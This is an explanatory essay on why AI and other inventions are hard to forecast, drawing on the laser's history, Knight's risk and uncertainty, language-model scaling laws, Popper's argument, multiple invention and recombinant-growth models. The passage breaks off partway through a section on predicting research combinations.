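# Why it is hard to foresee which AI research will lead to which inventions, and how AI innovations interact

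## What does it mean to say that AI inventions cannot be foreseen?

Technological forecasting is the attempt to predict what new technologies people will create and what those technologies will do. Artificial intelligence (AI), the field that builds computer systems for tasks that otherwise take human intelligence, is hard to forecast. Governments and companies spend heavily on AI research without knowing what it will produce, and regulators would like to act before a dangerous system exists. Scholars of technology call the regulators' problem the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easy to steer early on, but by the time its effects are known, steering it has become hard. The claim that nobody can foresee AI inventions covers several kinds of prediction, and a forecaster can do well at some and badly at others.

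The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), the handbook that national statisticians use to count spending on research and development, defines research roughly as creative, systematic work that adds to knowledge or finds new applications for it. One of its five tests for what counts is an uncertain outcome, meaning that nobody can say precisely at the start of a project what kind of result it will give or what it will cost. Some unpredictability is therefore part of research by definition, though a project can be uncertain in its details and still very likely to succeed.

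Here, an innovation is a single new element, such as an algorithm, a recipe for training a model, a chip design or a way of using a model. Economists often use the word more broadly, for the whole process of bringing something new to market. An invention is a working method, system or product that did not exist before, and it usually combines several innovations. The chatbot ChatGPT is an example. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a combination of several AI models with a chat window, filters and web access. A capability is something an AI system can do, whether or not anyone designed it to.

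### The linear model and its critics

The OECD divides research and development into three activities. Basic research seeks knowledge with no particular use in mind, applied research seeks knowledge for a practical aim, and experimental development turns knowledge into new or better products. The "linear model" of innovation treats these as stages, with basic research first, then applied research and development, then production and spread. *The Linear model of innovation* (Godin, 2006) noted that nobody had ever documented where the model came from. Its most famous slogan comes from *Science The Endless Frontier* (1945), in which Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told the president that basic research "is the pacemaker of technological progress".

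If the linear model were right, forecasting would mostly mean watching which discoveries laboratories made and waiting for the products to follow in order.

In 1986 Kline and Rosenberg argued in *An Overview of Innovation* that innovation usually centres on design rather than research, and that engineers mostly design with what they already know. Engineers who want a carburettor that mixes fuel and air down to the level of molecules first ask whether they know of a device that does it, then ask colleagues, search the literature and consult experts. They start research only if all of that fails. They often manage without the science. When Kline and Rosenberg wrote, nobody had an acceptable analysis of why a bicycle with a rider stays upright, though people had been riding and improving bicycles for a century.

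Their alternative, the "chain-linked model", keeps a central chain that runs from design through testing and production to the market, and adds links that the linear model leaves out. Feedback from users and failed tests informs the next design. Engineers can draw on stored knowledge and new research at any point in the chain. Technology also contributes to science by supplying instruments and raising new problems. For example, Thomas Edison, who despised mathematicians, had to hire one to analyse the parallel circuits in his lighting system.

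If problems in design and use determine what people research next, then some of the research behind a future invention has not yet begun, and forecasters cannot find it by surveying today's laboratories. This makes forecasting harder than a long delay between research and invention would.

The linear model still has defenders. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) accepts some criticisms but attributes many others to loose readings and unwarranted assumptions. Even Kline and Rosenberg allow that research sometimes starts the chain, and that the resulting inventions are often revolutionary, giving semiconductors, genetics and the laser as examples. Forecasters would most like to predict inventions of this kind. The laser is a fair test, because if following the research could ever predict an invention, it should have predicted this one.

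### Six questions, and how the laser answered them

Someone who tries to predict an invention may be asking any of the following:

- Will anyone make it?
- By what method will it work?
- When will it arrive?
- How large will its effect be?
- What will people use it for?
- Which other technologies will it combine with?

A laser produces an intense, narrow beam of light of a single wavelength. It works by pushing so many atoms into a high-energy state that light passing through them makes them release more light than they absorb. Albert Einstein worked out the underlying physics in 1916. In 1958 the physicists Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published a theory of how to build a laser, and teams at half a dozen laboratories set out to build one. Schawlow and Townes were right that a laser would work.

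The experts did much worse at predicting the method. Townes began with potassium gas, which corroded the seals of his glass tubes and darkened the glass, according to *Bright Idea*, the American Institute of Physics' history of the first lasers. Schawlow knew ruby well and had said publicly that one energy transition in it would not work. Theodore Maiman, at the Hughes Research Laboratory, had measured ruby more carefully. He reasoned that the light source need not shine continuously, bought a powerful flash lamp from a catalogue, and on 16 May 1960 produced the first laser light from the transition that Schawlow had ruled out. By the end of the year three quite different types of laser existed, so there was no single right method to predict.

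The timing of the laser's invention looks easy to predict from 1958, when the race to build one was under way and would end two years later, but much harder from earlier. Townes, in *The first laser*, asks why nobody built one by 1930, when at least some people already understood all the necessary physics. The American Institute of Physics answers that nothing brought the optics and the theory together until after the Second World War, when physicists used leftover radar equipment to study molecules and arrived at the maser, the laser's microwave predecessor. To predict the laser's timing, a forecaster in 1935 who knew all the relevant physics would still have had to foresee radar.

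Hardly anyone correctly judged how large the laser's effect would be. *Physical Review Letters* turned down Maiman's paper because its editor thought it offered little new. People told Townes, half joking, that the laser was "a solution looking for a problem", while newspapers wrote about death rays.

Predicting an invention's uses can require predicting which other inventions it will be combined with. Rosenberg's *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996) recounts that the patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first declined to patent the laser, reasoning that light waves had never mattered to communications. This was understandable at the time, because a laser is of no particular use to a telephone company without glass fibre to carry the light, and the fibre of the early 1960s was too crude. Once engineers had improved the fibre,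 the two together transformed the industry. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, and the first fibre-optic one, in 1988, carried 40,000.

Rosenberg adds that new technologies tend to arrive in a primitive state, so judging them means predicting decades of later improvement. Kline and Rosenberg cite the economist John Enos, who studied four petroleum-refining processes and found that improvements made after each was introduced cut costs considerably faster than its introduction had.

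Rosenberg picked his cases from the most important innovations of the twentieth century, so they tend to show forecasts that were too modest. A list of disappointments would make past forecasters look too bold. One example is the supersonic airliner Concorde, which he also mentions and which flew superbly but cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars. His examples show that well-informed people can be badly wrong, but not how often.

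### Risk and uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) distinguished risk from uncertainty. "Risk" means that the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar cases is known, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with fire insurance. An insurer cannot say whose house will burn next year but can say roughly how many will. Knight held that measurable uncertainty is in effect not uncertainty at all. "Uncertainty" means that the distribution is not known, usually because the case is so nearly unique that no group of similar cases exists.

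An invention is the first of its kind, so it doesn't fit well into any group. Rosenberg thinks "ignorance" describes the early days of the laser and the computer better than "uncertainty", because the people making decisions about them did not have even slightly informative odds on what the devices might become. People can fail to put odds on an outcome they have thought of, or, like Bell's lawyers, fail to think of the outcome at all.

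Anybody can put a number on anything, as Knight agreed, and forecasters do so every day. He observed that a person facing a single decision turns an opinion into something like "so many successes in so many trials" and then treats it like any other odds. But the person cannot check that number against a record or pool the case with others like it. Knight also thought the line between risk and true uncertainty was not absolute, because even true uncertainties become somewhat more regular when grouped by nearly any shared feature. Discoveries could therefore be fairly regular in total even if nobody can predict a particular one.

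### How a language model is made

Most of the AI inventions that now concern governments come from language models, which are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. These models depend on a design, data, computing power and some further training.

The design is a neural network, made up of many simple calculating units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights whenever the network gets something wrong. Nearly all leading models use a type of network called the Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017 for translation. Its distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that lets the model give more importance to some parts of its input than to others. For example, when the model reaches the word "it" in a sentence, it can draw on the noun that "it" stands for.

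Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Developers count it in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Pretraining uses the most compute. In this stage, the network reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

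Developers measure how well pretraining has gone by the model's loss, also called log-perplexity, on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is 0 when *p* is 1 and about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. The model's loss on the whole text is the average over its tokens, and lower is better.

Loss falls in a strikingly regular way as developers add compute, data and weights together. Researchers call the fitted curves scaling laws, and a common form is

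L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where *C* is compute, *E* is a floor set by whatever in the text is truly unpredictable, and *A* and *α* are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If *α* were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would close about a fifth of the remaining gap to the floor. A developer can therefore estimate the loss of a very expensive model before paying for it.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into a helpful assistant. In post-training, developers first train the model on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. The reward may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check that the answer is correct.

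Reinforcement learning of the second sort helped produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer. They use more compute for each question and do much better on problems that can be broken into parts. Developers then add other software around the model. If that software lets the model use tools, such as a web browser, to pursue a goal, the result is an AI agent.

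OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the strongest models are solving open problems in mathematics that professionals had thought about for years, and have begun to contribute to the design of their successors. The post also gives the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's own computer code. The model behind the first ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of chains of thought. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent. Nobody could have predicted from that ten-point rise that models would solve open mathematical problems, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* says it was not at all clear beforehand that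 such abilities would appear at those levels.

The same post concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically raises capabilities but leaves loss unchanged, so a forecaster who watched only the loss curve would have missed one of the main inventions of the decade.

The post's own forecast is odd by the standards of the six questions. The author expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

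## Is it impossible in principle to predict an invention?

The physicists who ruled out ruby and the lawyers who saw no use for the laser were mistaken, and better-informed people might have done better. But some philosophers have argued that certain predictions about inventions are impossible for anyone, however well informed.

### Tomorrow's knowledge

The philosopher of science Karl Popper aimed the argument at "historicism", his word for the belief that history follows laws that let people prophesy its next stages. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts, Popper had the main arguments of his book *The Poverty of Historicism* by 1935 but thought they showed only that historicism was a poor method. In a preface of 1957 he announced that he had refuted it on strictly logical grounds. The core of the refutation is short:

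1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

A critic in Mises Wire, an online magazine of free-market economics, considers the second step the key one. Popper's reason for it was that if people could work out today what they will learn only tomorrow, they would know it today. He also argued that a predictor, human or machine, cannot predict its own future results, because it would have to reach them first, and by then it is too late for a prediction. He held that this is also true of a whole society of predictors, so adding colleagues or a bigger computer does not help.

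Popper acknowledged that the argument covers less than its third line suggests. He claimed to rule out prediction only to the extent that new knowledge shapes events, and he thought economists, for example, could still predict what would happen under stated conditions. The second step also needs narrowing, because "the growth of knowledge" can mean either what people will learn or how much they will learn, how soon, and about which questions. Only predicting what they will learn is contradictory. A biologist can forecast that somebody will work out the shape of a particular protein within a year without knowing the shape. People can also guess a result before they know it. For example, a mathematician can write down a conjecture and correctly predict that someone will prove it.

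Alasdair MacIntyre, a moral philosopher, gave a more vivid version of the argument in *After Virtue* (1981), crediting Popper. In it, one of two people talking in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, spokes and hub, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done so. To predict an invention, a forecaster must say what it is, and anyone who can do that for a new idea already has the idea. MacIntyre limited the claim to radically new concepts.

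A person can explain an invention long before anyone can make one that works. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for something much like the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier that Bell Laboratories tried to patent in 1948. Brian Potter's *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025), a survey of historic inventions, notes that Lilienfeld probably never built his device and almost certainly could not have made it work with the materials of the day. Anyone who read his patent could have predicted the transistor two decades early. MacIntyre could reply that Lilienfeld had already done the conceptual part, and that nobody could have made the forecast before him. That seems right, but it is about all the argument proves.

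A forecaster can also describe an invention by the job it will do. For example, "something solid that amplifies a signal" describes the transistor without explaining how to make one. MacIntyre's argument applies only to forecasts of an invention's mechanism, not its function. Potter similarly counted an earlier description as a case of invention only if it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.

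Most research does not involve radically new concepts. About 80 percent of American research and development spending goes on improving existing products, according to the industry surveys that Rosenberg cites. Experts also misjudge improvements, though no logical barrier prevents them from predicting these. In 1940 a committee of the American National Academy of Sciences, which already knew what a gas turbine was, considered whether one could power an aircraft. It concluded that the turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, when existing engines weighed slightly over one. Within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

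### Why research is a bad bet for whoever pays

Economists also ran into this unpredictability when they asked who would pay for research. In *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), Richard Nelson argued that the closer a project is to basic science, the less certain its results are and the looser their connection to any practical goal. A company that pays for basic research may find that the results are useful mainly to others, perhaps in an industry it has never entered. Nelson inferred that companies with a wide range of products would fund more basic research, since a surprising result is more likely to fit something they sell. But even these companies would fund less than would be best for society, because much of the benefit goes to others.

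Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), treated invention as the production of information. If a company could deduce a project's output perfectly from its inputs, it would learn nothing from the project, which is close to Popper's point. Arrow gave three reasons why a free market would invest too little in research: it is risky, inventors capture only part of the value, and information costs almost nothing to reuse, so charging for it keeps people from using it. Insurance could spread the risk, but a researcher insured against failure has less reason to succeed. Arrow also noticed that buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Similarly, MacIntyre's forecaster cannot predict the wheel without revealing what it is.

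These arguments support public funding, but they don't help a government decide how much to spend or how to divide the money among fields. An essay at OpenMind, a publication of the Spanish bank BBVA, points out that this problem remains even though everyone agrees that basic research is likely to have unexpected benefits.

Rosenberg complained that this literature dwelt on whether an invention would work. He thought other uncertainties remain once it does. One is whether the complementary inventions it needs will arrive, as with the laser and glass fibre. Dynamos made electricity cheap from the early 1880s, and an industry using it to make aluminium emerged almost at once, but factories needed electric motors and then new buildings laid out around them. Forty years passed before electrification clearly raised productivity.

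People also tend to picture a new system as a supplement to the old one. In the 1830s they thought of railways as feeders for canals, and Alexander Graham Bell titled his 1876 telephone patent "Improvements in Telegraphy". Inventions made to solve narrow problems turn out to have uses nobody had in mind. The steam engine, for example, pumped water out of flooded mines for decades before it found other uses. Finally, somebody has to see what people would want. Guglielmo Marconi understood radio as well as anyone, but he expected shipping lines and navies to use it for private messages. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little schooling, imagined it bringing news and music to every household.

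These uncertainties are hard to combine because they are connected, and nobody knows much about how. Rosenberg concluded that there is little reason to believe that an optimal investment strategy exists.

Popper's argument also applies to the impact of an existing invention when that impact depends on a complementary invention nobody has thought of. Nobody can then forecast the impact without having the idea for the second invention. Bell's lawyers faced a very hard question, but one that people of the time could have answered. Crude optical fibre already existed, so someone could have said that lasers would carry telephone calls if the glass became clear enough.

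### When several people invent the same thing

Inventors often arrive at the same invention independently, which suggests that inventions are not entirely unpredictable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that it was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed.

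In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) held that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. He pointed out that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his stronger hypothesis from 1961, that all discoveries are in principle multiple (made independently by more than one person) and that those made only once need a special explanation. The legal scholar Mark Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that discoveries made only once often come from an accident or an error in an experiment.

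If Merton is right, a forecaster could predict an invention once the parts are ready and people are working on the problem. But a list of simultaneous discoveries, however long, doesn't show how common they are. The economist Matt Clancy collected attempts to measure this in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance of being beaten over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein structure in one database, 2.9 percent of proteins had more than one discoverer. American patent disputes suggest a far lower figure, around 0.02 percent of applications.

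Clancy then asks what would happen if a researcher dropped an idea. If the chance that somebody else publishes it is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is

(1 − p)^20

which is 67 percent when *p* is 2 percent and 54 percent when it is 3 percent. So on these numbers an abandoned idea is more likely than not to stay undiscovered for two decades. The formula assumes that *p* stays constant over time and is the same for every idea, and the second assumption is plainly wrong. In structural biology the proteins that looked most important beforehand attracted far more teams than the rest. If *p* is 10 percent for an important idea, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years drops to 12 percent.

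Potter's figures fit this. He took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia list of inventions that had a profound effect on history. In 105 cases he found more than one plausible description, serious attempt or success, and in 72 of those more than one inventor had succeeded or nearly succeeded. The results varied little by period or type of invention. He had to judge whether efforts were independent, which is often unclear. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his process for vulcanising rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's. But even if Potter wrongly counted a third of the 72 cases, more than one inventor would have succeeded or nearly succeeded in about a quarter of major inventions.

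War and politics have occasionally cut scientists off from each other for years. In the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell 85 percent from their prewar level, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart every year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for twenty years on a problem of a kind Soviet mathematicians had studied at length. Clancy compares knowledge to a tree with a robust trunk, whose branches and twigs could easily have grown elsewhere. He thinks the most fragile ideas are those whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards, because few people are looking for them. These ideas would also surprise a forecaster most. Potter's list includes some such ideas, such as electrical induction, and still has a high rate of multiples, though he calls this weak evidence.

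Even when several people independently make the same invention, outsiders may not be able to foresee it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany independently built jet engines in the 1930s. Both had engines running before the National Academy of Sciences' committee decided that a gas turbine for aircraft was impractical.

### Right ideas and wrong dates

The jet engine's inventors knew what they were building. People who can describe an invention long before anyone can build it can still get the timing wrong. *Timing Technology*, an essay on this problem by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, starts from a 1988 book by Stewart Brand about the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gwern found the researchers' expectations remarkably accurate, including their prediction that everyone would carry a pocket computer. Hardly any of the people in the book got rich from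 being right, because they were a few years too early or too late.

Virtual reality is the essay's strongest example. People foresaw it in the 1950s, and researchers repeatedly tried to build it for decades. Jaron Lanier, one of the pioneers, blames the delay on the cost of components, mainly sensors, displays and batteries, which no virtual-reality project could have brought down by itself. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, says that by mid-2008 someone could have built his headset for about $500, but nobody was paying attention. A forecaster would have needed to predict both the price of parts and when somebody would notice that a headset could be built cheaply.

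Researchers are poor judges of whether an invention is feasible yet, partly because few want to say that their field should stop for twenty years. In 1970 the AI researcher Donald Michie reported a poll in which most of his colleagues expected human-level machine intelligence in 10 to 100 years, a range so wide that it could hardly be wrong. They also broadly agreed that hardware was not the chief obstacle, but Gwern reckons that they needed at least a million times more computing power.

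The claim that the ideas are usually right deserves some suspicion, though. A forecast without a date can't be proven wrong, because its defenders can always say that it is early. Critics used to cite the videophone, shown at the 1964 World's Fair, as proof that technologists misunderstood what people wanted, but people later began making video calls on their phones. The laboratory in Brand's book was also trying to make its own predictions come true, and nobody has compiled a matching list of ideas that clever people foresaw and that never arrived.

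### Would history invent the same things twice?

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy asks whether people would invent the wheel, the railway and the computer again if history were rerun from the Stone Age. He treats this as a question about path dependence, meaning how much the starting point and early accidents determine where technology ends up. The thought experiment comes from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who believed that a replay of evolution would turn out radically different.

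Clancy's case for strong path dependence starts with small-scale replays of history, such as the wartime split in science, which produce noticeable differences. Technologies are largely combinations of other technologies, and the number of possible combinations is enormous. Even a hundred components give 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. People explore these combinations haphazardly, and only a few of the options they find get an early lead, often by accident. That lead then reinforces itself, as when typists learn the keyboard that offices already have.

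The huge size of the space may not matter, though, if the useful part of it is small. The regularities of nature are the same whichever route people take to them, so people could discover the same ones even if history had gone differently. Inventors, unlike biological evolution, can also look ahead and steer towards promising combinations. In some mathematical models, this ability to survey the options makes up for the falling share of good ones, and technology still grows exponentially.

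Clancy thinks path dependence is probably strong for the timing, order and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms would tend to turn up eventually in some form. Kelly leans towards inevitability and sees independent inventions of the same thing as a sign that technology converges, much as evolution sometimes does. The evidence favours Clancy, since the inventions that show convergence most clearly are the famous ones, which many people were after. According to an extract published by Gizmodo, every possible invention is inevitable in the trivial sense that someone will eventually make it, but few become dominant, and that is harder to guarantee.

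### Closed questions and hard ones

Two of the six questions about an invention, what method it will use and what it will combine with, are impossible in principle to answer in advance if the answer involves an idea that nobody has yet had. The invention's uses and the size of its effect are also impossible in principle to predict when they depend on a complement that nobody has thought of.

A forecaster who can describe what an invention should do can still ask whether anyone will make it, and when. The date is hard to predict because it depends on practical matters: the price of parts, the skill of the people working on the invention and whether anyone is interested in it. Popper's argument doesn't apply to how many inventions will appear or how fast a field will improve, so a forecaster can, without contradiction, trust a trend and have no idea what will keep it going.

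The strict impossibility also applies only to everyone's combined knowledge. One person can easily know what another will discover. Some of the mathematics that excited Diaconis around 1990 was already known in Moscow, and a Soviet colleague could have predicted parts of it years before. Similarly, when a regulator wants to know what a company will announce next year, the only obstacle may be the company's secrecy.

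A forecaster usually cannot tell which kind of difficulty a particular question presents, because nobody can list the ideas that people have not had yet.

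## How do existing technologies combine into new ones?

Many inventions join existing technologies in a new way, a process that economists call recombination. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) gives the laser as an example. The laser required highly reflective cavities, a material pure enough to amplify light, and a source of light at particular wavelengths. If most inventions arise this way, a forecaster could in principle list every possible combination and then try to predict which ones people will make.

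The list soon gets too long to write. Among *n* elements there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For combinations of any size, each element is either in or out, which makes 2^n possibilities. Taking away the empty set and the *n* single elements leaves

2^n − n − 1

combinations of two or more. Ten elements give 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations. Twenty give 190 pairs and 1,048,555 combinations. With 266 elements, according to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run technological progress, there are about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe.

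### When there are too many ideas to test

In *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) built a theory of economic growth on the arithmetic of combining ideas. He compared research to the work of an agricultural station that breeds new plants by crossing existing varieties. Researchers pair two existing ideas and spend money to find out whether the combination is useful. If it is, they can pair this new idea with all the others. Weitzman's example was Edison, who tried thousands of materials with the rest of his light bulb before he found a filament that worked. Other people could then use the bulb as a part in desk lamps and headlights.

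An example from *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1 percent of pairs produce a new one. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested, and these yield about 60 more. Growth looks steady for several rounds, but then researchers face 1.6 million new pairs in one round and 153 million in the next. If each test costs $1 million, the entire American economy of 2020, at $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year, enough for the 1.6 million pairs but far too few for the 153 million. From that point, the number of new ideas depends on the research budget. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is less people's ability to have ideas than their ability to turn the many possible ones into something that works.

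When researchers can test every pair of technologies, a forecaster only needs to know which pairs work. When they can't test them all, the forecaster must also guess which few they will choose. Many workable combinations will go untested for lack of money or attention, as Palmer Luckey says the virtual-reality headset did in 2008.

Weitzman gets steady growth by assuming that a constant share of combinations works. If ideas get harder to combine as they become more elaborate, growth can stop, and if they get easier to combine, growth can accelerate without limit. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) instead lets combinations differ in quality. In a simple version, quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. Half of all new combinations then beat an existing technology with a score of 0, about one in six beat a score of 1, and fewer than one in three million beat a score of 5. Improvements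 become rarer very quickly as technology advances, but the number of combinations also grows very quickly, and the two effects cancel to leave steady exponential progress.

Jones's researchers, however, can look over all the combinations without using resources, and spend them only on developing the promising ones. In a 2018 model by the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, researchers get worse at searching as the possibilities multiply, and progress slows. The economists accept that AI could help people find useful knowledge, but doubt that it could remove the limit on searching, because any searcher, however capable, eventually faces too many combinations.

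### Why a component's value depends on the others

How useful an element is depends on which others someone already has. Suppose that people can make exactly six products from five elements, A to E: AB, AC, BC, ADE, BDE and CDE. Someone who has A and B can make AB. Adding C lets her make two more products, AC and BC. Adding D instead gives her no new products, because every product that contains D also needs E. But if she already had A, B, C and E, adding D would let her make three more.

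D and E are complements, meaning that they are worth more together than the sum of their separate gains. A person with A, B and C who tested D alone and then E alone would discard both. People who test AI methods one at a time can make the same mistake.

If ABDE is also a product, the ranking of elements can reverse. Someone who holds A and B should still prefer C, which gives her two products, to D, which gives none. If she also holds E, she should prefer D, which gives her three products, to C, which still gives two.

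Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, found such reversals in real data. Using 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients, they counted how many recipes a kitchen could make only if it had a given ingredient. Cayenne is more useful than cocoa in a kitchen with all 381 ingredients (7,950 recipes to 4,801), but less useful in a kitchen with only 127 (43 to 89).

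Cayenne loses in the small kitchen because it tends to appear in complicated recipes, which have 10.6 ingredients on average, against 7.2 for recipes with cocoa. A cayenne recipe with *s* ingredients needs *s* − 1 others. If the cook holds a random *n* of the *N* ingredients that exist, the chance that she has all of those others is roughly (n/N)^(s − 1). So if her kitchen grows from *n* to *n′* ingredients, the expected number *u* of cayenne recipes of size *s* that she can make grows according to

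u(n′, s) ≈ u(n, s) · (n′/n)^(s − 1)

Tripling the kitchen therefore triples the number of two-ingredient recipes, but multiplies the number of ten-ingredient recipes by almost 20,000.

A cook could use this formula to forecast the reversal. Fink and colleagues sorted the recipes possible in the small kitchen by size, scaled up each group, and predicted 3,569 cayenne recipes and 1,485 cocoa recipes in the large kitchen. Both numbers are less than half the true ones, but their order is right. That order depends on a single cayenne recipe with eight ingredients, which contributes 3^7, or 2,187, of the predicted 3,569. Without it, the forecast for cayenne would have been 1,382, lower than the forecast for cocoa.

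Reversals are much more common in some fields than in others. Fink and colleagues found hardly any among the 26 letters that make up English words, but many among the 993 development tools behind 1,158 software products. A software company that always acquires the most useful tool at the moment can at first make about ten times as many products as one that plans for the long run, but it later falls behind. Fink and colleagues think that much of what people call serendipity is a reversal that nobody foresaw.

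Their method cannot help with an element that is not yet part of any product. Someone who holds A, B and D can make nothing with D, so scaling up the number of products that use D gives zero, however many elements she later acquires. The laser was such an element for a telephone company without good glass fibre.

### Technologies as parts of other technologies

In *The Nature of Technology*, the economist Brian Arthur argued that inventors make new technologies out of existing ones, which in turn consist of older ones. Fink and Teimouri (2019), in *The mathematical structure of innovation*, illustrate this with GPS, which consists of atomic clocks, satellites and receivers. An atomic clock in turn consists of lasers, microwave cavities and vacuum chambers. GPS is itself a component of guided missiles and earthquake monitors.

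Once a combination works reliably, people name it and treat it as one part, which makes the next invention easier. If a supplier sold D and E already combined as a single part F, the products ADE, BDE and CDE would become AF, BF and CF. Someone who has A and B would then gain as much from F as from C. But every new part also adds to the combinations people must search, so packaging everything would be a mistake.

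Fink and Teimouri measured this balance in English words, in recipes, and in 1,363 medical therapies made from 901 drugs. For every combination of up to five components that appears in at least one word, recipe or therapy, they tested whether turning it into a single part would help someone with a random set of parts make more things. Few combinations passed in cooking (9,839 of 65,157,341) or language (4,426 of 128,413), but 1,381 of 3,130 drug combinations did. In all three domains, 97 to 99 percent of the combinations that passed were complete words, recipes or therapies rather than fragments.

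Fink and Teimouri take this as support for Arthur, but some of the result probably follows from how they set up the test. When someone turns a complete word into a single part, that part already counts as a word she can make, while a fragment doesn't.

If Arthur is right, errors in long-range forecasts compound. New technologies consist partly of earlier ones, so a forecaster who misses one will also miss whatever people build on it. Fink and Teimouri think this helps explain why long-term technological predictions have a poor record.

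### Two centuries of patents

Patents are closer to actual technologies than letters and ingredients, which are easy to count but only stand-ins. Examiners at the United States Patent and Trademark Office choose from about 161,000 codes to label the technologies that make each patent new. When they add a code, they reclassify older patents, so the same codes cover all patents since 1790.

Youn and colleagues used these codes to study patents granted between 1790 and 2010, and found that 77 percent carry at least two. Nearly half of nineteenth-century patents had only one code, but that share has since fallen to about 12 percent. New codes appeared about as fast as new patents until roughly 1870 and then much more slowly, while the number of code combinations kept growing in step with the number of patents. About 60 percent of patents introduce a new combination and the rest reuse an existing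 one, a ratio that has barely changed in almost two hundred years. Knight expected this kind of regularity from pooling uncertain cases. A forecaster can predict that about 60 percent of next year's patents will contain a new combination without being able to predict what any of those combinations will be.

Inventors have tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Youn and colleagues suggest that many would be useless, and that training, markets and professions keep inventors on particular paths.

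Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, found that new combinations of technologies were less useful on average than familiar ones, but their usefulness varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs. He measured a patent's usefulness by how many times later patents cited it, and compared this with how familiar inventors already were with its components and their combination.

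New combinations can be worse on average than familiar ones and still produce more breakthroughs. As a hypothetical example, suppose that familiar combinations score 10 on average, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 3, and new ones score 8 with a standard deviation of 6. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, about 4 in 10,000 familiar combinations score above 20, compared with about 230 in 10,000 new ones.

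Fleming expected inventors who used familiar components to get less variable results, but heavy reuse of components eventually made results more variable. According to AcaWiki's summary of his paper, *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, this suggests that the most effective inventions are very new combinations of familiar, frequently used components. Bardhi and Callander (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Recombinant Search*. In their theoretical model, the best way to explore is to move gradually, joining a familiar idea from one field with a novel idea from another.

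### Predicting the next combination

If inventors mostly combine things in habitual ways, a model of their habits should be able to predict what they will combine next. Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, built such a model from nearly 20 million biomedical papers, 541,448 physics papers and about 6.5 million American patents. They treated each paper or patent as a combination of subject keywords or codes. Their model gives keyword 1 a share θ₁(d) in each hidden topic *d*, with the shares adding up to 1, and a popularity r₁. The expected number of papers that combine keywords 1 and 2 is

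λ = r₁ · r₂ · Σ_d θ₁(d) · θ₂(d)

with more factors for larger combinations. Researchers are therefore likeliest to join popular things that belong to the same topics.

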